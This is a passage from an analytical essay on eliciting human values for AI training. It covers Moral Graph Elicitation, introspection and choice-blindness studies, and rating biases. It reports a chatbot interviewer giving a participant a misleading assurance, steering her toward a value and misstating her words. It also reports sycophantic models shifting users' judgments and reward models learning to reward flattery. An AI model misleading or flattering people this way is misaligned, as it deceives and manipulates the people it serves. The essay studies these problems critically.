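The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, so each arrow is based on an average of no more than 15 judgments. It contained only one small cycle, a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the one before it, and the researchers ignored the arrows in it. People seldom disagreed about which value in a pair was wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute reported that 71 pairs had enough votes at the time, and it dropped only two because of disagreement. That may reflect real agreement among Democrats and Republicans, as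 the institute believes, but one-sided transition stories would produce the same pattern.

Participants liked the process, a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot about divisive subjects. Of those who answered the follow-up survey, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and people with very ideological opening answers felt this as much as everyone else. About 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 percent said they had gained respect for the other participants.

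Another figure, 89 percent, needs more care because it is described in four different ways. In the main text, participants saw their own card with two neighbors, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 percent thought their card's position was fair. According to the abstract, they judged the whole moral graph to be fair. According to an appendix, 89 percent of people whose value lost endorsed the winning value over their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* later reports the figure as agreement that both the process and its output were fair. The main text gives the most specific account, in which each participant's judgment concerned only three of the 85 cards. Ruth could consider her card's position fair, given how people voted, and still prefer her own card to the one above it.

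The researchers also ran two control studies, each with 300 participants, on Pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Anthropic had used Pol.is for Collective Constitutional AI. One study repeated Anthropic's request for help choosing rules for a chatbot and began with 25 of the original statements. The other asked how ChatGPT should answer the abortion question. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher than Pol.is on every survey question about legitimacy, such as whether participants trusted the process.

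People probably prefer being interviewed to voting on a list of statements. But the two procedures differ in almost every respect, from the chatbot's personal attention to the chance to see where one's own value ended up, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the preference. The Pol.is group with the abortion question was at a further disadvantage because its 25 starting statements were initial chat responses from the other trial, the raw material that the interviews were designed to improve.

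Klingefjord and colleagues hope that wiser values will rise in the ranking as more people take part, even if nobody has decided in advance who the experts are. To test this, they searched the abortion interviews and found 60 participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These people had articulated 20 different values, and the most common, in 22 percent of the conversations, was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added arrows from more participants, this value climbed to the top of the PageRank results. When they ranked values by direct votes instead, it slipped slightly.

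This is the most interesting finding in the paper, and asking people about their own lives may have helped make it possible, since the researchers could identify relevant experience only where participants mentioned it. But the finding concerns a single value in a single scenario, and roughly four in five of these conversations led to some other value, so it doesn't show that values drawn from experience generally rank highest.

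The researchers also tested whether a card written for one question would help with another. They showed participants a mix of cards from their own scenario and from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose 38.2 percent of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3 percent of those from the other two.

Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalize. They may be right, but cards too generic to be tied to any particular situation would produce the same result. A card about attending to "signs of genuine curiosity in the user" would suit almost any ChatGPT conversation. The selection of cards makes it harder to tell which explanation is right. From a pool of popular and recent cards, the software showed each participant the six closest to their own value, so many cards that would have seemed out of place had already been removed. A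 better test would include situations where a given card should not apply and check that participants leave it out.

### What happened to one participant's story

The paper includes one complete interview, in which the person's story hardly affected the resulting card.

The participant, who had chosen the abortion question, begins by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot replies that the participant seems to regard life as sacred and to believe in "aligning actions according to religious teachings". It asks for a personal story only after this, so it suggests a value before she has described any experience.

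She answers with scripture, and the chatbot asks again. This time she says she once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself. Over the next few answers she describes how scared she was, how her faith has matured since, and how she now thinks about other people's feelings. She adds that she "did not fully consider the full outcome" of her actions. In its summary, the chatbot tells her that she reflects on the full outcomes of her actions, even though she regrets not having done so then.

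The card that follows is titled "Religious Adherence" and instructs ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. It leaves out her fear, her concern for others and her change of mind. It mentions feelings of "loyalty and blessing", although she had used neither word. The card is close to what the chatbot suggested in its first reply and looks more like a rule than a value.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values in this format are hard to fake because people learn what to pay attention to only by living by a value. That argument is much weaker if a language model fills in the list.

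The participant approves the card on condition that it applies only to Christians. The chatbot assures her that the card would guide ChatGPT only in its interactions with her. This assurance is misleading at best, because the Meaning Alignment Institute describes its goal as a single model for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures. She repeats her condition, the chatbot thanks her, and the interview ends with the card unchanged.

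Other interviews may have gone better, since this one was a hard case. It opened with the answer that an automated rating had marked as the most ideological response to the abortion question. The participant would probably also count as one of the 60 people with relevant experience, and "Religious Adherence" is very different from "Informed Autonomy".

The trial can't show whether stories usually improve the cards, because every participant talked to the same chatbot with the same four strategies, and the paper doesn't report how many of them told a story. To find out, researchers would need to compare a chatbot that asks only direct questions with one that always asks for a story first, with interviews of equal length. One commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the forum post that announced the paper, raised a similar point, asking whether the team had data on what happens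 when the process changes in sensible ways.

### The Meaning Alignment Institute since the trial

The researchers did not train a model for the 2024 paper. To demonstrate the cards, one of them chatted with GPT-4 about a child who refuses to take Ritalin, using a prompt that told the model to look up suitable cards. The Meaning Alignment Institute had already cautioned that participants were judging only the process, and that satisfaction would probably fall once a moral graph had consequences some of them disliked. The team said in the paper that it was training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred that model.

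Results of that kind don't seem to have appeared. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord promised a model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The final report on the same page contains no findings, only a note that the project had found its funding elsewhere. The larger graph was also a different kind of graph, since *Research Applications*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's list of its projects, describes it as synthetic.

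The Meaning Alignment Institute released a small model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024. According to its model card, the attentional policies in its training data came from a chain of prompts, and no paper accompanies the model. The training data therefore followed the format of values cards without drawing on anyone's interview.

Since then, the Meaning Alignment Institute has moved on to larger themes. In June 2025, it posted a proposal for AI-based market intermediaries. In July 2025, its *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a research program to align AI systems together with the institutions around them, because a company whose AI system does exactly what the company wants can still harm people if the company's goals are bad. In February 2026, the institute posted thoughts on the new constitution for Anthropic's Claude models.

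The program's main paper, *Full-Stack Alignment*, followed in December 2025. It presents Moral Graph Elicitation as an example of a "thick model of value", one with enough structure to distinguish a lasting value from a slogan or a craving. It describes the 2023 trial again but reports no new one. It calls thick models "still mostly theoretical" and lists as open questions whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations, and whether values expressed as attentional policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways users would endorse.

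The same paper warns that when a specification comes out of long conversations with an AI system, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. The warning is about specifications written as unstructured text, but it applies equally to an interview in which a chatbot proposes a value and asks the participant to approve it.

The work has received little outside scrutiny. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that the whole agenda has about five full-time staff, and no independent group appears to have repeated the trial. The most substantial criticism is in another comment on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*. The commenter liked the paper but thought the good results came more from GPT-4's ordinary common sense in applying the cards than from how the cards define a value. The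 commenter also thought that optimizing a model hard to write text people rate highly on those values would lead to the usual problems, including an incentive to manipulate the raters.

Testing whether the result of an interview predicts the participant's answers is a more demanding check than asking whether the participant is happy with it. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a procedure in which people play through moral dilemmas about privacy in a role-playing game and a language model writes a moral profile of each player. The researchers judge the elicitation by how accurately the profile predicts the player's answers. Someone could test Ruth's card the same way, by giving it to a model and checking whether the model can predict which answers she would choose for parents she has never heard of.

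## Who should say what a story means?

Ruth could say what her story about the fractions means herself, as in SenseMaker. A trained researcher could read it along with several hundred others and sort them into themes, which is how social scientists often analyze interviews. Or a language model could read it and return a value in seconds.

The storyteller, a researcher and a model may well disagree about what a story means. Ruth says that her son has to be able to tell her when he is stuck. A researcher might see a mother who feels guilty about missing the effects of an illness, and a model might generate "listen before you punish".

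### The case for the teller

Ruth's story is fewer than 70 words long, and she knows a great deal that isn't in it. She knows how her daughter took the same rule, and whether she herself would have sat down next to her son if she had thought he was being lazy. The Cynefin Company makes a similar point in a blog post, arguing that anyone who relies on machine interpretation assumes that the meaning is in the text and that an algorithm can pick up every subtlety there.

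The company also calls it a moral issue that the people being studied should help interpret what they said. If a developer trained an assistant on "Ruth's values" and a researcher had decided what those were, Ruth could fairly object even if the researcher had described them accurately. She is the authority on what she cares about, but not on why her son kept quiet or what an assistant should tell other parents.

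There is also a more philosophical argument for letting Ruth say what her story means. She may never have put this value into words before the researcher asked. By putting it into words, she may be partly deciding what to care about from now on, and nobody else can decide that for her. But if her value forms during the interview, the labels on a triad or a chatbot's suggestion can influence it, so this is also a reason to worry about who is asking.

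### Do people know their own reasons?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people apply a general theory about why anyone would do it. This feels like introspection, and it gives the right answer when the theory happens to fit.

In one of their studies, 52 passersby said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

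In another study, researchers gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, yet 86 percent of those who had read the passage said it made the extract more moving.

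The same article reports the most useful study for choosing an interpreter, by Nisbett and Bellows. Participants read a woman's job application and judged her. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and compared each detail's actual effect with the effect participants reported. The actual and reported effects had a correlation of 0.94 for judgments of her intelligence, but -0.31 for how much participants liked her. People who guessed the effects without seeing the application were about as accurate as the participants on every judgment.

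So Ruth may have no special insight into what made her sit down on the fifth evening. But the result gives no reason to trust the researcher's explanation over hers, because the researcher would be guessing from the same common theories. A model trained on what people write about each other would probably do the same.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied an effect to avoid looking foolish, or may have been right that something else mattered more. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. The critics also objected to the statistics in the job application study, reanalyzed it, and found clear evidence that participants had some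 access to their own reasons.

A more important reply for stories is that these studies asked people what had caused their judgments, and a value is not a cause. Ruth can be wrong about why she sat down, perhaps because she was really just tired of shouting, and still be right that she wants her son to confide in her.

How much this reply protects a story method depends on the question the method uses. Ruth can answer "What matters to you here?" by saying what she endorses. But to answer "What do you pay attention to when you choose?", the question behind a values card, she has to report on her own thinking, which Nisbett and Wilson doubted people could do. Klingefjord and colleagues' exact definition of a value therefore turns each card into a claim about how a person actually chooses, and that claim can be false.

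### Choice blindness

In later experiments, researchers changed people's answers without telling them. People often fail to notice the change, and then explain a choice they never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried it on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements on a nine-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". About half the participants rated abstract principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be forbidden from large-scale email monitoring.

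The questionnaire was on a clipboard rigged with a magician's trick. When participants turned the first page over, a slip of paper with some of the statements on it stuck to the back of the board and exposed reversed versions underneath, while the participants' marks stayed in place. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

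Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one. The missed reversals moved people's answers an average of 4.4 points along the scale, so the original opinions weren't lukewarm. Even when participants had marked the end of the scale, they missed almost a third of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions did no better than others. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged from transcripts of the explanations that 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally against their own earlier position at least once.

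Hall told Scientific American that he didn't feel the team had fooled people, and that the experiment showed "how open and flexible people can actually be". One could also argue that anyone who sees her own pen mark next to a statement has good reason to think she meant it. But the effect may go beyond politeness or trust in one's own handwriting. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in such experiments have come to like the substituted option more, at least in the seconds after the swap.

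### Stories and ratings are both affected

This evidence also counts against ratings, since Hall and colleagues used an agreement scale much like the one on which Ruth marked 4. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarizes the first well-known choice-blindness experiment, from 2005, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter handed them the picture they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed 87 percent of the swaps at the time and still had not detected 70 percent by the end. If the faces were answers A and B, the explained choice would be a pairwise label with a reason attached.

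The stockings experiment is an even bigger problem for ratings, because position distorted the choice itself and not just the explanation. A developer who collects only clicks never sees a bad explanation, but that doesn't make the clicks more reliable. Position effects in ratings are easier to correct than made-up reasons, though, because showing the two answers in random order cancels out the effect across many labels.

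A story might make a swap easier to catch. If someone moved Ruth's dot from trust to consistency, her account of the tablet and the fractions would still contradict it. Researchers could test this by moving some dots, or reversing a line on some values cards, and then asking people to explain them.

Values cards need the test most, because a chatbot writes them and participants only approve them. The woman in the abortion interview did not object to a summary that reversed one of her own statements. Hall's experiment makes participants' high approval of merged cards less reassuring.

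### Do experts and tellers read stories differently?

Snowden argues for self-interpretation partly by claiming that experts get stories wrong. In the same blog post, The Cynefin Company reports that it has compared experts' tags with the tellers' tags and that "they tend to differ". The post gives no figures and doesn't describe the stories, the experts or the size of the difference.

The claim is plausible, but a difference between tellers and experts would prove little by itself. Two experts would also disagree with each other, and Ruth might put her dot somewhere else if she saw the triad again next week. The gap between tellers and experts is interesting only if it is larger than both of these differences, and even then it wouldn't show who was right.

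A proper comparison wouldn't take much work. The tellers' half of the data already exists, since the Lebanon project alone collected 1,422 stories with marks. Two researchers and a language model could mark a few hundred of them without seeing the tellers' answers. For new stories, the researchers could also ask tellers to repeat their marks a week later.

The company also objects that experts can't keep up with large numbers of stories, and that managers have learned to ignore experts whose results they don't like. Language models have largely removed the first problem because they can tag thousands of stories in an afternoon, so the main concern now is how well they read them.

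### Language models as readers

In *Story Morals* (2024), Hobson and colleagues asked a model for the morals of stories and compared its answers with those of human readers. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) cites their work among studies showing that models can write plausible morals for texts in widely used languages such as English and Chinese.

Many different morals can be plausible for the same story, so plausibility is an easy standard to meet. *Lessons Without Borders?* uses a harder one. Readers from different cultures may draw different lessons from one story, so the paper tests whether models reproduce the variation among human readers, rather than whether they find a single correct moral. This is closer to what value elicitation needs, because a model that always gave the most popular reading could agree with most people and still leave out the unusual views that a developer collects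 stories to find.

But a model could pass this test and still misread Ruth, because the test compares it with other readers, who know no more about her than a researcher does. Most of them might accept "listen before you punish" as the moral of her story. Ruth would probably reject it as a general rule, because taking away the tablet had always worked with her daughter.

### *AI and My Values*

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared a language model's reading of people's values with those people's own answers. Twenty volunteers in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot instructed to behave like a good friend, with no mention of values in its instructions. Each sent 159 messages on average. They also filled in a standard questionnaire with 57 statements, three for each of 19 values such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A language model then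 answered the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only their chats.

The model's scores for the 19 values correlated with the participants' own at about 0.58. It gave the same answer as the participant 30 percent of the time and came within one point 64 percent. On a six-point scale that isn't very impressive, since a model that always answered 4 would be within one point of half the possible answers. Some of the correlation may also come from values that most people share. A model could achieve some correlation by always ranking being good to friends above having power over others.

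The figures for single values suggest that the model was much weaker at telling people apart. Yun and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Agreement ranged from 0.01 for freedom of thought to 0.48 for humility. The model also tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

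Participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model's answers. Fifteen chose their own and five chose the model's. They chose before seeing the model's reasons, so those reasons can't have swayed them.

Some of the five later blamed the questionnaire. One had misread several questions. Another said Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of a scale. A third felt the model had done best on the questions where his own answer had been "this one depends". These are familiar weaknesses of surveys, and they make the 0.58 harder to interpret, because either the model or the questionnaire could have been wrong when they disagreed.

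The study is also limited evidence about stories, because the material was ordinary chat about work, films and dinner. Nobody asked participants to describe an experience that mattered to them or explain what it showed, so the model had to infer a lot from passing remarks. It concluded that one man didn't care about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, even though he had rated wealth 5 out of 6. A prompt like Ruth's would produce more relevant material, though much less of it.

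### When a portrait persuades

One participant, P6, had given 5 out of 6 to a statement about the importance of a secure and stable country. The model gave it a 2, explaining that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had just never come up in the chats. But when P6 read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

The model wrote all its explanations in the first person, as if the participant were speaking, which probably made them easier to adopt. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report that some participants changed their view of themselves on the spot, and several noticed themselves doing it. The researchers call the danger "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to steer them.

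P6's reaction resembles choice blindness, except that nobody hid anything from him. He could see both scores and still talked himself into accepting one that may have been wrong. His agreement doesn't show whether it was, because a fluent explanation could have persuaded him either way. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the views of the 13 participants who left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues state that they measured how people perceived the portraits, not whether the portraits were accurate.

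People may be especially ready to defer to a model on moral questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes a study in which 501 American adults rated moral explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo as more morally correct and trustworthy than explanations from other participants. That model is now very old, and current models write far more persuasively.

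Still, participants didn't always accept the model's ratings. The model gave one woman 6 out of 6 for avoiding shame because she had said she felt "embarrassed to exist". She kept her own rating of 3, explaining that she doesn't much care what others think of her. Some participants also changed their minds for good reasons, such as realizing they had misread a question. A good friend's remark can also change how someone sees herself, and few people would object to that.

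If Ruth interprets her story before she sees anyone else's reading, the researcher has a record of what she thought on her own and can see whether a model's suggestion changed it. Asking her again a few weeks later would show whether the change lasted. Yun and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, including showing people the messages each inference is based on and giving reasons for and against it.

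Ruth should then have the final say on what she values, but she shouldn't be the only reader. If a researcher or a model picks out the line about her son's sister, the next question to Ruth could be whether she would also have sat down next to her daughter. That question would probably reveal the condition in Ruth's view, and she would find it harder to simply agree with than a finished portrait.

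## Are stories less biased than ratings and surveys?

Ruth can have the final say on what her story means and still give a distorted answer, because the way a researcher asks can push people in one direction. Unlike random error, this kind of bias remains however many answers the researcher collects. If ten thousand parents slightly prefer the longer of two replies, a reward model will learn that preference very reliably.

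Nobody seems to have tried all three methods on the same people and compared the biases. Separate studies suggest that stories avoid some problems of ratings and surveys but have others, which researchers have measured much less. So there is no good basis for calling stories less biased overall.

### Length and formatting

If answer A had three paragraphs with the key phrases in bold and answer B had four plain lines, Ruth might choose between them partly on layout.

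*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested whether an answer's presentation affected about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The study added terms for length, formatting and language to the Bradley-Terry formula to separate the effect of presentation from the general popularity of the model that wrote the answer. An answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3 percent higher odds of winning. The increase was 11 percent for bold text and 16.8 percent for a more varied vocabulary.

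These effects are small in any one vote. Between two otherwise equal answers, 8.3 percent higher odds raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent. But the effects add up over many votes, and adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. A longer answer may be more complete, and wanting a complete answer isn't a mistake. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better.

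Earlier results were mixed too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters liked longer answers until the answers became repetitive. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no discernible difference in length between the answers people chose and those they rejected. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) has the most worrying evidence. In its clinical cases, the winning answers were systematically longer, but answers that won more often tended to do worse on the criteria that matter most for safety.

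### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also ran an experiment on tone. They told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, hid this instruction from paid raters, and asked the raters to mark factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves.

| Tone of the answer | Answers with errors, according to raters | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
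|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but raters marked errors in them less than a third as often. The researchers concede that their own check was not strictly unbiased. The models are long out of date, but the weakness is in the raters, so better models don't fix it.

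*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect depends on the subject. The researchers used software to find the features that distinguish preferred answers in seven datasets, holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset labelled by crowdworkers, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. On Reddit, definitive answers won 8 points more often. In PRISM, where people talked with models about values and controversies, answers that asserted definite opinions won 8 points less often. People may like confidence when they want advice but dislike it when they want room to disagree.

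### Flattery

Raters may also favor answers that tell them they are right, a common explanation for why chatbots flatter users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user, then compared the answers that people had chosen and rejected.

In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Many pairs tied on agreeableness, which makes these gaps look smaller. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52 percent in Community Alignment.

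Agreeing with a user is often right, so the cases that matter are those where the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment it was -2.3, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, Ruth's ratings should be fairly safe from it, because another parent wrote the prompt. But who wrote the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because raters in Community Alignment also started their own conversations. The instructions and the range of answers offered probably matter too.

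Replacing Ruth with an AI rater could make flattery worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers to be more flattering and asked people and models to choose between the versions. People picked the flattering version about half the time, and commercial models picked it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

### Scoring answers singly or in pairs

A developer could ask Ruth to score each answer from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between them. If she had a settled opinion, the same answer should win either way.

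Bansal and colleagues had people judge 500 pairs of answers in two ways, by scoring each answer separately and by choosing between the two. The two methods agreed on only 40.6 percent of the pairs. Most of the disagreements involved a tie, such as two answers that both scored 5 although people preferred one of them when they saw the two together. In 14.2 percent of the pairs, the answer with the higher score lost the direct comparison.

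Comparison may well be better than scoring. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers judged AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. The researchers had used different prompts to produce work at three intended levels of quality. When lawyers compared two pieces at a time, their rankings closely matched the intended order, with an average correlation of 0.91. When lawyers from the same pool scored each piece against a detailed list of criteria, the correlation was 0.15, and the scoring took more than twice as long. The researchers set the intended order themselves, though they based it on a senior lawyer's advice.

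People can often see that one answer is better without being able to list the reasons, which favors pairwise labels. Story methods rely on stated reasons, so they may lose some of that judgment.

### Corrections to labels

Training can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong one. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features, including length, jargon and vagueness. In their test pairs, these features correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (-0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's choices (0.36).

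They then added training examples in which the losing answer had been rewritten to be wordier, vaguer or more flattering. On average, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but for flattery it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent because the correction went too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar overcorrection for length, which some of the best reward models now penalize. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for length alone can push a model towards flattery or a confident tone instead.

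Writing the criteria down helps only if someone also checks how they work. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model built from readable criteria. Trained on an AI model's labels, it learned to reward flattery, even though the written principles guiding those labels discouraged flattery. Because the criteria were readable, a developer could see this and prevent the model from giving flattery a positive weight.

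Values that people draw from their stories could have the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions based on values such as empathy and supportiveness. Instructions that emphasized these values produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. The team had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones had effects in both directions. But Ruth's values card, "Safe to Be Stuck", looks like the risky kind, because a careless grader could read it as an instruction never to tell a parent that she is wrong.

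Bias is easier to correct in labels than in several thousand stories, because developers can search the labels for it and correct it in bulk. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples produced a 37 percent gain on a safety benchmark without reducing general performance.

### Survey answers

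Survey researchers have long studied biases in survey answers. One is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. For *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), the Pew Research Center randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to answer the same questions by phone or online. Of those interviewed by phone, 62 percent said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44 percent of those who answered online, without an interviewer.

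This is a concern for any study that asks parents about shouting. The usual remedy is to let people answer in private, which also works for stories.

Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Schuman and Presser gave some respondents the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent agreed. In a comparable group, about 57 percent agreed with the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame. Some people must have been ready to agree with either statement. Agreement bias might partly explain Ruth's 4 on the item about firmness, and the researcher could check by giving other parents the opposite statement.

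A common remedy is to make people choose between two opposing statements, which makes the survey item similar to a pairwise label. Values cards are also prone to this bias, because participants only have to approve them.

The order of questions also affects answers. *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (Moore, 2002) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When each man was asked about first, 50 percent of respondents said yes for Clinton and 68 percent for Gore, a gap of 18 points. When each was asked about second, the figures were 57 percent for Clinton and 60 percent for Gore, a gap of 3 points.

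Hosking and colleagues found something similar among people rating AI answers. Those who had just checked an answer for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. Triads presumably have the same weakness, since answering a triangle about trust could influence how someone answers the next one. Putting the questions in random order spreads the effect evenly across a group, but doesn't remove it from Ruth's answers.

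### Which story people tell, and how they remember it

Ruth's son must have done his homework without a fight on most evenings, but she told the researcher about four evenings of shouting, partly because she had been asked about a fight and partly because those evenings were memorable.

In *The Least Likely of Times*, Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) asked subway passengers to recall a time when they had missed a train. Passengers who could pick any occasion described one about as bad as the occasions described by passengers told to pick the worst. Those who had to recall several occasions described more ordinary ones. This suggests that asking Ruth for three stories about homework instead of one would be an easy way to reduce this bias.

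Unusual events may still best show what people value, because people have to decide what matters most when things go wrong. But such events aren't necessarily common, and an assistant trained mostly on stories about crises might treat every late worksheet as a sign of hidden distress.

People also tidy up events in memory. For *Recollection versus Imagination* (2020), Sap, Horvitz and colleagues collected nearly 7,000 short stories. Some writers described a memorable event from their own recent past, and others invented a story from a summary of such an event. The researchers used a language model to measure how smoothly each sentence followed from the ones before. Invented stories flowed more smoothly, while recalled ones contained more specific events. Among the recalled stories, those about events that people had often thought or talked about flowed more smoothly, perhaps because retelling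 had made them more orderly.

Ruth's story is suspiciously neat, with four bad evenings and a revelation on the fifth. Perhaps there were six bad evenings and the truth came out gradually. Such changes matter little if the researcher only wants to know what she values, but they matter much more if a developer takes the story as evidence that sitting down next to a child works.

### Who tells stories, and who tells them well

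A parent who writes vividly may have more influence than one who writes "he wouldn't do it, I got cross, we sorted it out". There is little direct evidence that this happens with values, but the French voters' preference for a varied vocabulary suggests that readers reward good prose. SenseMaker's marks offer some protection against this bias, since each dot counts the same however dull its story. Letting people speak instead of write probably also helps those who find writing hard.

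Other people tell no story, or tell someone else's. *The association between perceived psychosocial support and resilience among Venezuelan migrant women* (Josic, Stoner and colleagues, 2025) used 9,339 SenseMaker stories that earlier researchers collected in Brazil, Ecuador and Peru. The prompts allowed people to talk about someone else, and 2,480 of the stories (27 percent) were not about the teller. This option may make it easier to raise a painful subject, but the marks then record an outsider's view.

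The researchers had also recruited people at places such as border crossings and aid distribution points. Josic and colleagues suspect that this missed women who had already settled in and who may have had more support and coped better. A large sample doesn't fix this. Surveys and rating tasks also depend on who agrees to take part, but telling a story takes more time and reveals more about a person than clicking an answer, so the people who refuse are probably more unusual as a group.

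### Leading by the interviewer

A human interviewer can lead people with a nod or a follow-up question. An AI interviewer has no face to read, and researchers can use the same instructions for every interview. Early results are encouraging. In *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* (2023), Chopra and Haaland had a chatbot interview several hundred people about why they did not own stocks, and most participants preferred it to a human interviewer. In Geiecke and Jaravel's *Conversations at Scale* (2024), trained sociologists graded transcripts of AI interviews as comparable to those of an average human expert.

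Neither measure would detect whether the interviewer led the participant, though. A participant can enjoy an interview that suggests answers to her, and an expert can think a transcript is excellent without knowing what she would otherwise have said.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, came closer to measuring it. They asked 800 people to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. They randomly gave half the participants a model that endorsed their actions and the other half one that did not. Afterwards, those with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the model's answers 9 percent higher in quality.

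The models in this study gave advice rather than conducting interviews, and no group thought about the conflict alone. Part of the gap may therefore have come from the other model persuading people that they were wrong. Either way, a short chat changed how people judged an episode from their own past, and story interviews also ask people to make such judgments. If an interviewer had told Ruth she was right to be consistent about the tablet, she might have ended up with a card about discipline.

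An AI interviewer may also become more agreeable as it learns about the person, and a story interview consists almost entirely of personal details. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation full of personal details also raised it, even when the details belonged to someone else.

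Developers could directly measure how much an interviewer leads participants. Half of the participants would get an interviewer that suggests a value early, as happened in the interview about abortion, and the other half would get one that only asks questions. If the two groups ended up with different cards, the difference would come from the interviewer.

### Do balanced labels protect SenseMaker from social desirability?

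SenseMaker's users often say that its design guards against people answering in ways that make them look good. Josic and colleagues list protection from this social desirability bias as a strength of their study and attribute it to the balanced labels.

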